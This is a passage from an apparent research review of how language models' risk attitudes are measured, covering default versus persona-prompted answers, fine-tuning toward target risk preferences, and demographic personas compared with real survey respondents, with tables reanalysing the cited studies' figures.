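Ouyang and colleagues treat a model's default score as a stable disposition, an "intrinsic" preference that influences all of the model's decisions about risk. But developers train chat models to reply as a helpful and careful assistant, so the score may instead reflect what such a character would say. Mikaelson and colleagues draw a similar distinction between attitudes a model might have of its own and attitudes it adopts because it expects its users to hold them.

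If models have dispositions, a model that is bolder than others in one task should also be bolder in very different tasks. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models from 2025. The models steered a drone through wind, sorted emergency patients by urgency and invested in a simulated market. In each task, the models also rated the danger from 0 to 100, so the researchers could compare how boldly the models acted when they perceived the same level of danger.

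Five of the six models kept the same order in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Leaving out a model after seeing the results usually weakens a finding, but this one remains fairly strong. If the three orders were random, the chance that any five of the six models would keep the same order in all three tasks is at most about 1 in 2,400.

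Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models give stable answers because they calculate each option's average payoff and choose the option with the higher one. This calculation gives the same result however the question is worded, so it would look like a stable, risk-neutral disposition. As evidence, they found that earlier GPT models came closer to risk neutrality when they could reason before answering or see all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

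An analysis of the models' written reasoning found that most older models could already calculate the average payoff, but they let details of the scenario override it more often than newer models did. Some cautious answers were just as stable. When a bad outcome would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, the models avoided the gamble, and rewording the question barely affected their answers. A fixed rule for a type of situation, whether bold or cautious, may therefore be enough to explain stable answers.

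In the survey of 50 models, 4 per cent of Llama 2 7B's answers described the model as risk-loving, compared with 94 per cent for a compressed copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The copy also staked $5.20, while the original staked $1.39. Differences in software or settings may have contributed, but an attitude that changes this much between two copies of a model is not very stable.

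The evidence for a character is more indirect. The low ethical scores on DOSPERT fit an assistant trained to behave well. The choice tasks of 2026 are a better test because they changed only who would receive the tokens. Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 9.6 when choosing for itself and 7.8 when choosing for a person. For Claude Opus 5, the values were 9.1 and 8.0. These models seem to adjust their answers to the caution they expect of people. GPT-5.6 Sol and three others made no meaningful adjustment, so this explanation does not fit every model.

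Claude Opus 5 was also strongly risk-averse when the gamble was over its own autonomy. It chose to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review over an even chance of 80 or 10. Its stated reasons were that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its errors. One would expect this choice from an assistant trained to accept human control, even if it had no general dislike of risk. However, a model's explanation may not reveal the real cause of its choice.

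Sun and colleagues found that the six models' attitudes to risk fell within a narrow part of the range they measured in 100 people. They attribute this to alignment tuning, which may push models from different companies towards a similar cautious assistant, but they did not compare models before and after tuning to test this. Even the tuning experiment by Ouyang and colleagues cannot show whether a model's answers reflect a disposition or a character it plays, because further training could change either.

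Asking a model to play someone other than the assistant is a better way to test whether its default attitude to risk is its own or belongs only to the assistant character. If the attitude is the model's own, some of it should remain in the new role, so when a bold model and a cautious one both play a cautious investor, the bold model should take more risk. If it belongs only to the assistant character, it should largely disappear. The fully tuned Mistral model still staked nothing when told to be risk-loving, which fits the first prediction, but a fixed habit of answering zero would produce the same result.

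## Risk-averse and risk-loving impersonations compared with the default

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Rational Investors?*, made an early comparison between a default and an impersonation. They wrote 40 scenarios with questions that each offered a risk-loving, a risk-neutral and a risk-averse answer, and tested a set of models on them with and without telling each model it was risk-averse. GLM4 switched its preferences as instructed and Qwen-14B partly did so, but Xuanyuan-13B gave the same mix of answers either way. Researchers at that time therefore could not assume that a model would act on such an instruction at all.

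### One changed line, three models

Cho and colleagues tested three models from 2024, and all three acted on their assigned personas. The researchers ran the Schwab form 100 times per model with each of four opening lines. The table gives the average risk scores.

| Opening line | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse individual | 11.42 | 9.70 | 8.95 |
| Risk-neutral individual | 21.73 | 17.90 | 21.83 |
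| Individual investor (default) | 24.68 | 20.00 | 19.68 |
| Risk-seeking individual | 38.96 | 34.00 | 38.53 |

A risk-averse or risk-seeking label changes a model's score on this questionnaire more than the choice of model does. The smallest change from either label, Gemini's fall of 10.30 points, is about twice the largest gap between two models' default scores.

Each model's default score is within three points of its score under the risk-neutral persona and at least ten points from its scores under the other two. The risk-neutral personas' totals of 18 to 22 suggest that the models took "risk-neutral" to mean "moderate", so the similarity does not show that the models are risk-neutral by default in the economist's sense. A client who is risk-neutral in that sense picks the riskiest of the five investment plans, which alone earns 10 points.

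The Mistral model in Ouyang and colleagues' study seems to have done the same. When told "You are a risk-neutral agent", it put an average of 4.32 out of 10 into the stock market fund, where a risk-neutral respondent would put in 10. It averaged 3.79 on the Eckel-Grossman gambles, where a risk-neutral respondent would score 5 or 6.

The word "investor" in the default line could explain why GPT-4o and Gemini have slightly higher default scores than risk-neutral scores. This explanation does not fit Llama, whose default score is lower than its risk-neutral score.

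The labels also affected the other half of the form, which covers time horizon. GPT-4o's average time score was 16.86 out of 18 by default and 12.31 when impersonating a risk-averse individual. Gemini's was 18 for every opening line except "risk-seeking", where it fell to 10. Llama's stayed between 16.7 and 17.7.

Gemini's 8-point fall comes entirely from its answer to the second time question, about how long the money should last once withdrawals begin. It answered the first time question, which is worth up to 10 points and covers when withdrawals will begin, identically for all three risk labels. Gemini's answers for the risk-seeking individual were to start withdrawals in 11 years or more and then spend all the money in less than two years.

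The definition of risk-loving doesn't imply such a plan. The plan still affects the recommended portfolio, because Schwab's chart combines the time and risk scores, and a shorter horizon points to a more conservative portfolio. For Gemini's risk-seeking persona, the time score counteracts the risk score. For GPT-4o's risk-averse persona, both scores make the recommended portfolio more conservative, so it may change by more than the risk score alone would suggest.

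### Six open models on the Grable and Lytton scale

Wang and colleagues made the same comparison with six small open models, using five cautious, five neutral and five aggressive prompts. The scores below are on a scale from 13 to 47 and are averaged over 20 runs.

| Model | Cautious | Direct (default) | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.36 | 27.76 | 31.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.92 | 26.92 | 38.16 |
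| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.69 | 25.64 | 42.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.92 | 22.72 | 44.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.96 | 27.84 | 33.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.48 | 24.92 | 31.40 |

Every model was more risk-averse than its default when given the cautious persona and more risk-loving when given the aggressive one. The two Instruct models, which their developers had trained to follow instructions, moved furthest. Their cautious and aggressive scores are 27 and 29 points apart, out of a possible 34. Before that training, the gaps for the same two models were 10 and 20 points.

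The small shifts may reflect a failure to follow the prompt rather than a firm attitude toward risk. A model that often fails in this way will give some answers more or less at random, and purely random answers average 30 on this scale. The aggressive scores of Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B are barely higher than that.

Wang and colleagues further handicapped the DeepSeek model, which normally reasons at length before it answers, by limiting every reply to 50 tokens, a few dozen words. They also had to show it sample questions with one-letter answers to get replies in the right format. Its small shift is therefore weak evidence of how a reasoning model responds to a persona when it can reason at length.

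### Dividing by the room left on the scale

In eight of these nine models, the bold persona moved the score further than the cautious one did. A default below the middle of the scale leaves more room above than below, so models that responded equally to both personas would show the same pattern. The result therefore doesn't establish that models play bold characters more readily.

One way to adjust for this is to divide each shift by the largest shift that was possible in that direction:

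share of room used, bold persona = (persona score − default) / (highest possible score − default)

share of room used, cautious persona = (default − persona score) / (default − lowest possible score)

This requires knowing the lowest and highest possible scores on each scale. The Grable and Lytton scale runs from 13 to 47. In Schwab's 2021 edition, the risk points add up to a maximum of 44, and no average in the study exceeds that. The minimum is less certain. A client with no investment knowledge gets 1 point, and the most cautious answers on willingness, losses and plans get none. Cho and colleagues also list cash among the possible past investments, so the minimum is 1 if cash gets no points, as seems likely, and 4 if it gets as many as bonds.

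For GPT-4o's risk-seeking persona, taking 1 as the minimum, the calculation is

(38.96 − 24.68) / (44 − 24.68) = 14.28 / 19.32 = 74 per cent.

For its risk-averse persona, it is

(24.68 − 11.42) / (24.68 − 1) = 13.26 / 23.68 = 56 per cent.

| Model | Fall, points | Rise, points | Fall, share of room | Rise, share of room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Schwab form* | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 14.3 | 56% | 74% |
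| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.3 | 14.0 | 54% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | 18.9 | 57% | 78% |
| *Grable and Lytton scale* | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 3.4 | 43% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 11.2 | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.0 | 16.5 | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.8 | 21.9 | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.9 | 5.5 | 19% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3.4 | 6.5 | 29% | 29% |

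On the Grable and Lytton scale, the general tilt towards boldness disappears when shifts are measured as a share of the available room, meaning the distance from a model's default score to the end of the scale. The six models rose by an average of 10.8 points in the risk-loving impersonation and fell by 6.6 in the risk-averse one, which are 50 and 52 per cent of the available room. Individual models still lean one way or the other. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, rose by more points than it fell but used more of the room below its default than above it.

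On the Schwab form, adjusting for the room available on the scale changes which model looks asymmetric. GPT-4o's rise and fall are nearly equal in points, but its default is above the middle of the scale, so the rise covers a considerably larger share of the available room. Gemini's rise is more than a third larger than its fall in points, but barely larger as a share of the room. If the scale's minimum is 4 instead of 1, Gemini's fall becomes 64 per cent of the room and exceeds its rise, so the direction of its asymmetry is not worth interpreting.

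The drop in Schwab scores may also understate how cautious the risk-averse personas are. A cautious person who knows investing well and has owned bonds gets 10 points from those two facts, even with the most cautious answer to every other question. The three risk-averse personas average between 9 and 11.5. Cho and colleagues report only totals for each persona, so their results don't show whether these points came from knowledge and past investments or from some remaining willingness to take risks.

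### Do the impersonations exaggerate?

The Grable and Lytton scale allows a rough comparison with people in the large online sample of Kuzniak and colleagues, in which the mean score was 27.5 and the standard deviation 5.5. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the most cautious tenth averaged about 18 and the boldest tenth about 37.

Both Instruct models scored well beyond these figures, with cautious scores of 14.7 and 15.9 and aggressive scores of 42.2 and 44.6. About one person in a thousand would score 44.6 or more. The minimum score is 13, so a cautious score of 14.7 means that, on average, fewer than two of the 13 answers differed from the most cautious option.

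The prompts described a retiree who cannot afford any losses and a trader "completely unfazed by volatility or total loss". Real people in those positions might score just as extremely, but only their own answers to the questionnaire could show whether they would. If the personas are meant to represent cautious and bold people in general, the extreme scores are a caricature.

The plain labels Cho and colleagues used would make a fairer test. "Risk-averse" describes a large share of the population, so a typical risk-averse person should score only moderately below average. Testing this would require either Schwab scores from a large human sample or using the same labels with the Grable and Lytton scale.

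The less responsive models produced scores that look more lifelike. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 21.4 as the risk-averse persona and 31.2 as the risk-loving one, which would be unremarkable for a cautious and a fairly bold person. These averages probably result more from poor instruction-following than from a realistic idea of either character, since random answers pull any score towards 30.

A model can also exaggerate a persona by giving less varied answers than people with that trait would. When Ouyang and colleagues told a version of Mistral tuned for helpfulness that it was risk-loving, it rated its willingness to take risks at 10 out of 10 in all 100 runs.

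### How much of the default shows through

The Schwab results only weakly support the idea that a model keeps part of its default risk attitude when it is assigned a persona. GPT-4o's default score is 5.00 points higher than Llama's, indicating more willingness to take risks. GPT-4o still scores 2.47 points higher when both models impersonate a risk-averse individual, but only 0.43 higher with the risk-seeking persona and 0.10 lower with the risk-neutral one.

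Results for the six models on the Grable and Lytton scale suggest that a model's risk attitude does not persist across roles. Models that were bolder than the others by default also tended to be bolder in the cautious role, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between the two sets of scores. But they tended to be less bold than the others in the aggressive role, where the correlation with default scores was −0.54.

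If a model's default risk attitude carried over into its assigned roles, both correlations should be positive. Differences in how closely models follow the prompt explain the pattern better, because a model that barely follows it will seem too bold in the cautious role and too timid in the aggressive one. With only six models, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the pattern is only a reason to doubt that the default attitude carries over.

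### A tuned model that stays cautious

The large shifts are hard to reconcile with Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion that alignment tuning creates a caution that prompts cannot easily override. They based this conclusion on their tuned versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. Before the task, they told each version that it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent, and they ran each task 100 times.

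The table shows the average scores of the risk-loving agents. The percentages show how much the instruction raised each version's score above its default, as a share of the largest possible increase.

| Version of Mistral | 0-to-10 question | Stake out of $10 | Eckel-Grossman (1–6) | Share in fund (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.04 (47%) | 8.76 (71%) | 5.37 (58%) | 7.23 (33%) |
| Harmless | 9.09 (76%) | 9.00 (84%) | 5.37 (68%) | 7.12 (37%) |
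| Helpful | 10.00 (100%) | 8.62 (74%) | 2.06 (2%) | 8.70 (58%) |
| Honest | 9.87 (97%) | 4.01 (4%) | 2.00 (0%) | 7.30 (28%) |
| All three | 6.22 (36%) | 0.00 (fell) | 2.00 (0%) | 3.92 (7%) |

The researchers' text gives the original model's stake as $8.16, while their table gives $8.76, but the difference does not affect their argument. The table does contradict their claim that the original model is the boldest under every instruction. When told to be risk-loving, three of the four tuned versions rated themselves bolder than the original did on the 0-to-10 question. The harmless version also used more of its available room than the original in all four tasks, so it was more responsive to instructions, not resistant to them.

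The evidence for persistent caution therefore comes mainly from the version tuned on all three principles, and it varies by task. On the 0-to-10 question, that version rose by 2.17 points, more than the original's 1.76, and still scored lower than the original largely because it started lower.

In two of the choice tasks, the model's answers could reflect either caution or a habit of repeating one answer. In one, it staked nothing in every run where the researchers assigned it a risk attitude, even a risk-loving one. In the other, the Eckel-Grossman task, it always picked option B.

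The fund task gives the best evidence of real persistence. The fully tuned version's answers varied from run to run, so the model was not simply repeating one number. Yet the instruction barely changed its average, which was 3.92 as a risk-loving agent, 3.43 as a risk-neutral one and 3.61 as a risk-averse one.

Several things could reconcile this with the large shifts elsewhere:

- *The type of tuning.* The short exchanges that Ouyang and colleagues used for tuning did not need to involve playing a role. Commercial developers train for safety and for following instructions together. The researchers describe GPT-4o as extensively aligned by its developer, yet its score on the Schwab form rose by 14 points in response to one changed line. Alignment tuning as such evidently need not make a model resist a persona.
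- *The type of question.* Some items on the two questionnaires nearly repeat the persona's label, and a model can answer those by compliance alone. The tuned versions resisted most in choice tasks. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Grable and Lytton scale also contains gambles, and an Instruct model that scored 44.6 must have taken nearly all the boldest options.
- *The type of prompt.* "You are a risk-loving agent" is a bare label. The aggressive prompts of Wang and colleagues describe characters with goals, which gives a model more to work with.

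Running the label prompts on tuned versions of the other four models, including GPT-4o, would test the first explanation directly. The evidence for the resistance so far comes from only one fully tuned copy of one small model from 2023.

### Personas, examples and further training

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of changing a model's answers: assigning a persona, placing examples in the prompt, and training the model further. They first chose a target attitude, such as a CRRA coefficient of 1 (moderately risk-averse) or −5 (strongly risk-loving). They then used a formula with that coefficient to generate thousands of choices between pairs of gambles, with a little randomness, and tried to make the model's choices match the formula's.

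The researchers showed models up to 40 of the formula's choices in the prompt and asked them to continue in the same spirit. This did not work, and adding more examples did not bring a model's choices on new gambles any closer to the target.

Further training worked much better. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the formula's choice. In direct preference optimization, it learns to make the preferred option more probable relative to the rejected one. The models agreed with the target on 58 to 97 per cent of new gambles after supervised fine-tuning and on 85 to 98 per cent after direct preference optimization. Because of the randomness, even the formula could predict only 94 to 99.9 per cent of the choices. Wang and colleagues concluded that further training is the most stable and effective method, while personas produce only a qualitative change.

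Their questionnaire results complicate that ranking. They gave the Grable and Lytton scale to the models trained by direct preference optimization, using the neutral prompts. Training on a coefficient of −5 raised scores by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 10.8 for the aggressive personas. Training on a coefficient of 1 lowered scores by 0.9 points, compared with 6.6 for the cautious personas. In all six models, the persona moved the score further than training did in both directions.

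The models trained to be strongly risk-loving scored between 28 and 31. An agent with a true coefficient of −5 would take the boldest option on every item with stated odds and would score 36 or 37 even with middling answers to the other eight items. The trained models had learned to choose boldly between pairs of gambles formatted like the training data, but much of that boldness did not carry over to a differently worded questionnaire.

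Training is therefore better suited to matching a specified attitude closely in one type of decision. A persona prompt shifts answers across a whole questionnaire in seconds, but gives little control over the size of the shift.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether training on money gambles changed a model's answers about other kinds of risk. They gave the 30-item DOSPERT questionnaire to Qwen2.5-7B and to three versions trained on different CRRA coefficients. For each item, they asked ten times how likely the model was to take the risk and ten times how risky it seemed. The version trained on a coefficient of −5 was the most willing to take financial risks. The ethical, health, recreational and social scores differed much less between versions, which suggests that the training mostly changed the model's answers about money.

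The same version also rated the activities as less risky than the other versions did, so it wasn't simply giving higher numbers, which would have raised both sets of ratings. The result is still surprising, because a CRRA coefficient describes how an agent weighs a known risk, not how large that risk is. The training seems to have taught the model something broader than the formula, perhaps a general association between bold choices and the way bold people talk about danger.

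## Personas with an age, income or nationality, compared with real people

Cho and colleagues also gave the Schwab form to their three models with personas that stated an age, a level of wealth or an amount of investing experience, but no attitude to risk. The table gives the average risk scores over 100 runs.

| Persona | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their 20s | 29.86 | 24.09 | 23.33 |
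| In their 30s | 26.97 | 24.00 | 20.31 |
| In their 40s | 23.32 | 22.00 | 20.97 |
| In their 50s | 19.87 | 21.05 | 15.20 |
| Below average wealth | 13.18 | 8.05 | 7.13 |
| Average wealth | 19.20 | 17.00 | 18.51 |
| Above average wealth | 29.56 | 31.00 | 30.81 |
| No investing experience | 9.64 | 9.00 | 5.15 |
| Some experience | 24.73 | 20.00 | 23.24 |
| Professional experience | 26.78 | 26.04 | 24.09 |

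In all three models, personas in their 20s scored highest of the four age groups and those in their 50s scored lowest. The difference was about 10 points for GPT-4o but only 3 for Gemini. Wealth made a bigger difference. Gemini's scores for the poorest and richest personas were 23 points apart, almost as far apart as its scores for the risk-averse and risk-seeking labels.

### Points for experience

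Every model scored lower as a person with no investing experience than as a "risk-averse individual". The form also gives points for knowledge and past investments, so the lower scores do not mean that the models consider beginners more cautious than people who avoid risk. Under the 2021 scoring, those two answers alone could put a professional 17 points above a beginner, if a client who has held only cash gets no points for that.

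The actual gaps between the two personas were 17.1 points for GPT-4o, 17.0 for Gemini and 18.9 for Llama. All three models also changed their answers about willingness to take risks and about reacting to a loss, so attitude must still account for some of each gap, but the totals alone don't show how much.

Including the same two questions may also make caution in the other answers harder to see. If the persona with some experience claims limited or good knowledge and the professional claims extensive knowledge, that difference alone would raise the professional's score by 3 to 7 points. The professional scored only 2.1 points higher with GPT-4o and 0.9 points higher with Llama, so under this assumption the professional's other answers were more cautious. Adding up only the three questions about willingness, losses and preferred plans would remove the problem.

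The same problem affects the wealth results, though less severely, since the models also changed their answers about knowledge and past investments when the persona became richer. But the gaps for Gemini and Llama exceed 17 points, so at least 6 points of each gap must come from the other questions. Even those points may reflect how much a rich person can afford to lose rather than a taste for risk.

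The effect of wealth can also reverse in a different task. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled in a simulation as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The poor persona had the highest average risk score, 63.4, compared with 40.2 for the middle-income persona and 17.5 for the rich one. These results show that models don't always portray poor people as cautious. They don't necessarily conflict with the Schwab scores, because a person can keep their savings in cash and still buy lottery tickets.

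The rich and poor personas differed by 4.15 standard deviations, which the study calls extraordinarily large by the conventions of psychology. But those conventions are meant for differences between people, not for the results of a single model.

### The investor GPT-4 plays by default

Cho and colleagues did not give the form to people, so their results cannot show whether the age and wealth effects are realistic. In *AI and Perception Biases in Investments*, Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to people and to GPT-4. They surveyed 1,272 Americans online in October 2023 and March 2024, and treated 1,350 runs of GPT-4 as simulated respondents. Both groups rated stocks, bonds and cash from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). These ratings measure attitude to risk only indirectly, since a person may dislike stocks because they expect poor returns or don't understand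 the market.

In 150 of the runs, the prompt gave no age, gender or income. The researchers divided the human participants into eight groups by gender, age (above or below 39) and income (above or below about $54,000), then worked out which group was most likely to have produced each run's three ratings. In 83 per cent of these runs, the most likely group was young people with high incomes, who made up about a quarter of the human sample.

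By default, GPT-4 rated stocks higher than any of the eight human groups did, so even the best match between them was not necessarily a good one. GPT-4's average rating in these runs was 4.6, compared with 4.2 among young men with high incomes, the group that liked stocks most.

Fedyk and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-4 was playing a young high earner or just preferred assets that grow. They took simulated answers that came with an age and an income, reversed the ratings so that young high earners disliked stocks, and put up to 20 of these examples in the prompt. With 20 examples, GPT-4's answers most resembled those of older people with low incomes in more than half of the runs. The researchers concluded that the model copies whatever view it attributes to young high earners. But if most of the original ratings of stocks were favourable, most of the reversed ones were unfavourable,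 and GPT-4 may have copied the most common rating in the prompt regardless of age or income.

In the other 1,200 runs, the personas included a gender, an age range and an income range, with 150 runs for each of the eight groups. The researchers compared the model's average rating with people's average rating for each group and asset, and found a correlation of 0.73 across the 24 pairs. Part of that correlation arises because both people and the model generally rated stocks above cash, but the correlations within each asset were also fairly high, at 0.78 for stocks, 0.77 for cash and 0.58 for bonds.

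Fedyk and colleagues say that the bias disappears once the prompt includes demographics. A correlation can't show this, because it doesn't measure how high the ratings are or how much they differ between groups. If GPT-4 had rated stocks one point too high in every group and doubled every gap between groups, the correlation for stocks would still be 0.78.

Six differences between groups were statistically significant for both real people and GPT-4's personas, and five of them ran in the same direction. For example, men rated stocks higher than women did, and older people rated cash higher than younger people did. The exception was bonds, which real women rated lower than men did, while GPT-4's female personas rated them higher than its male ones. One possible reason is that the model associated women with safer investments, and bonds with safety compared with stocks.

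### A simulated respondent for each real one

In *Is Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk-Averse?*, Lim compared GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with 15,000 people, in equal numbers from national surveys in the United States, Australia and Germany. For each person, Lim gave the model a persona with that person's characteristics, including age, gender, education, income and work, and collected ten answers. The answers range from 1 (taking substantial financial risks) to 4 (taking none), so a higher number means more risk aversion, the reverse of the scores above.

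The people averaged 3.33 and the model 2.98. Higher scores mean less willingness to take financial risks, so the model overstated how willing the people were. The people most often chose 4, meaning they would take no financial risk, while the model most often chose 3, meaning an average amount.

Lim converted the German survey's 0-to-10 scale. The conversion rule as printed would make the boldest Germans the most risk-averse, but Lim's correlations show the German sample as more risk-averse than the others, so the mistake is probably only in the text. A more serious problem is that the Germans described their general willingness to take risks, whereas the model answered a question about investments. This may be one reason the model differed most from people in the German survey.

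The correlation between the model's answers and the people's was 0.36. In a check on 1,988 answers for the American survey, the model gave the same answer as the person 35 per cent of the time. Answering 3 every time would have matched 39 per cent of the time. In another check, GPT-4o matched more answers than GPT-4o-mini (49 of 100 against 41), but this sample is small.

Lim also estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding several others constant. A positive number means more risk aversion.

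| Characteristic | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.215 | 0.126 |
| Employed | −0.106 | −0.374 |
| Married | −0.115 | −0.277 |
| Each further year of education | −0.059 | −0.071 |
| Each further year of age | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The model got the direction of all five effects right, but only the effect of education was near the right size. It made the effect of employment three and a half times too large and the gap between women and men too small. Lim describes the model as exaggerating women's risk aversion, but this estimate does not support that. Income had almost no effect among real people but made the model's personas more willing to take risks. Lim suggests that income overlaps with education in the human data, but the correlation between the two is only 0.01.

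We can also use these surveys to roughly check the age effect in the Schwab scores. If we convert Lim's correlations into slopes without holding anything else constant, risk aversion rises over 30 years of age by about 0.15 points among the people (5 per cent of the scale's range) and 0.47 in the model. When the persona's age changed from the 20s to the 50s, Gemini's Schwab score fell by about 7 per cent of the range, Llama's by 19 and GPT-4o's by 23. The questionnaires differ too much for a precise comparison, but GPT-4o and Llama probably exaggerate the effect of age.

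### Lotteries in four cities

The model was more willing to take risks than people in both of these surveys, but in a study of lotteries, the models were mostly more cautious. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) used choices that people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing had made for earlier research. They told GPT-4o and o1-mini, two models from 2024, each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and had the models play the same nine or ten lotteries. The table shows the average CRRA coefficients, which are higher for more risk-averse respondents.

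| City | People in sample | Real people | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

Some of these errors are very large. One Sydney lottery paid 20 or 0.5 with equal probability, for an average of 10.25. A respondent with the real Sydney average risk-aversion coefficient of 0.420 would value it at about 7.3, while one with GPT-4o's coefficient of 1.387 would value it at about 1.7.

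Song and colleagues report excess caution in all four cities. But in their table, o1-mini is less cautious than real people in Hong Kong, at 0.509 compared with 0.765. About three quarters of the respondents came from Hong Kong.

The prompt told the models to focus on comparing the options' average payoffs. Someone who followed this literally would be risk-neutral, so the instruction does not explain why the models were so cautious. But it does mean the study tested a persona combined with advice on how to choose.

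The differences between cities are weak evidence about the effect of nationality. The amounts in the Hong Kong lotteries were numerically 100 times those in Sydney, and the lotteries in Dhaka and Nanjing were of a different type. The Dhaka sample was mainly taxi drivers, all of them men. To isolate the effect of nationality, a researcher could change only the city and keep the lotteries and the rest of the persona the same.

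For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the researchers also translated the prompt into Chinese. They expected this to help, since most of the original respondents had answered in Chinese, but it moved every estimate further from the human one.

| City and model | Real people | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, GPT-4o | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 |
| Hong Kong, o1-mini | 0.765 | 0.509 | 0.390 |
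| Nanjing, GPT-4o | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 |
| Nanjing, o1-mini | 0.130 | 0.229 | 0.250 |

Only GPT-4o's change for Nanjing is large. The other three changes are at most 0.12. Song and colleagues used one translation of one prompt, so some of the difference may come from its wording. They suggest that models trained mostly on English miss cultural cues in Chinese. Their printed sample prompt is in simplified characters, which are standard in Nanjing but not in Hong Kong, so it suited the Hong Kong group less well.

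### What counts as the right answer?

Researchers without matching human data need another standard to compare models against. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, used earlier research, which has generally found women more risk-averse than men and older people more risk-averse than younger ones. They had one language model write 400 personas, half of them women, each in a paragraph of about 125 words. Two small models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, then completed three tasks for each persona.

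| Task | Llama: men | Llama: women | OLMo: men | OLMo: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "risk-averse" | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16.0% | 90.0% |
| Dollars out of 10 invested in shares | 6.33 | 5.11 | 7.13 | 6.50 |
| α, estimated from gambles | 1.218 | 1.219 | 1.005 | 1.005 |

The last row comes from prospect theory. In the researchers' version, a gain of x dollars has the value x^α and a loss of x dollars has the value −λx^β. A higher α means more willingness to gamble for gains, and a λ above 1 means losses weigh more than gains. The models chose between a gamble and a series of sure amounts, and the researchers fitted α, β and λ to the point where each persona switched between the gamble and the sure amount.

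The gap between male and female personas is very large when the model picks a label, modest when it invests $10, and absent when it chooses between gambles. If willingness to take risks is normally distributed, Llama's labels imply that the average man and woman are about 2.3 standard deviations apart. In Lim's surveys, the estimated gap was 0.215 points, or 0.28 standard deviations.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models could not handle the more complex task. Another possible cause is that the prompt stated the average payoff of every gamble, so a model could easily compare that figure with the sure amount and ignore the persona. This would fit OLMo's α of almost exactly 1.

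Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) added a Risk Disparity Score to the version of their paper presented at a conference in November 2025. It is meant to assess whether a model's answers are appropriately risk-averse or risk-seeking for each persona. Any such score depends on who decides what is appropriate. Even if earlier research shows that women are more risk-averse on average, "risk-averse" is not necessarily the correct answer for a particular woman. If a score measured only whether answers for men and women differed in the expected direction, a model that labelled every woman risk-averse and every man risk-loving would score well.

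The training method in the first version has a similar weakness. The researchers trained the model to prefer statements that fitted its own label for each persona over statements that did not. Llama had labelled 94.5 per cent of the women risk-averse, so training on those labels would strengthen the exaggeration. The training mainly changed how the models treated losses. For personas described as bold about both gains and losses, Llama's λ fell from 0.42 to 0.16, while its α hardly changed.

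### Accurate averages or stereotypes?

A model's answers could reflect real differences between groups or common beliefs about those groups. The direction of a difference is not enough to tell which, because many common beliefs about age, gender and risk are right about the direction. *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* used role-play to look for bias between social groups, and the same question applies to its results, because a gap between two personas is a bias only if it differs from the gap between the real groups.

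The sizes of the differences between personas give mixed evidence that models rely on stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini got the education difference about right, exaggerated the employment difference and understated the gender difference. A model that had simply absorbed stereotypes would probably exaggerate the gender difference too. Llama and OLMo did exaggerate it heavily, but only when choosing a label. Models seem to get the direction of group differences right but are unreliable on their size, and the error depends on the type of question.

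A model can match a group's average answer and still miss the differences within the group. If half of the group answers 2 and the other half answers 4, a model that always answers 3 gets the average right but matches no one's answer. A firm that used these simulated answers to estimate how many clients refuse all risk would conclude that none do.

Lim's results show how easily this can go unnoticed. The standard deviation of all answers was 0.77 for people and 0.72 for the model, which Lim takes as a sign that the model reproduces human variation fairly well. But the characteristics in the analysis, together with the survey and year, explained 63 per cent of the variance in the model's answers and only 23 per cent in the people's. From these figures we can split the spread into two parts:

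| Standard deviation | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Explained by those characteristics | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Left over among similar people | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The model exaggerated the differences between groups and understated those among similar people, and the two errors nearly cancelled out in the total variation. The lack of variety is clearer in the unconverted 0-to-10 answers, where at least a quarter of the real people answered 0 but at least three quarters of the model's answers were 4 or higher.

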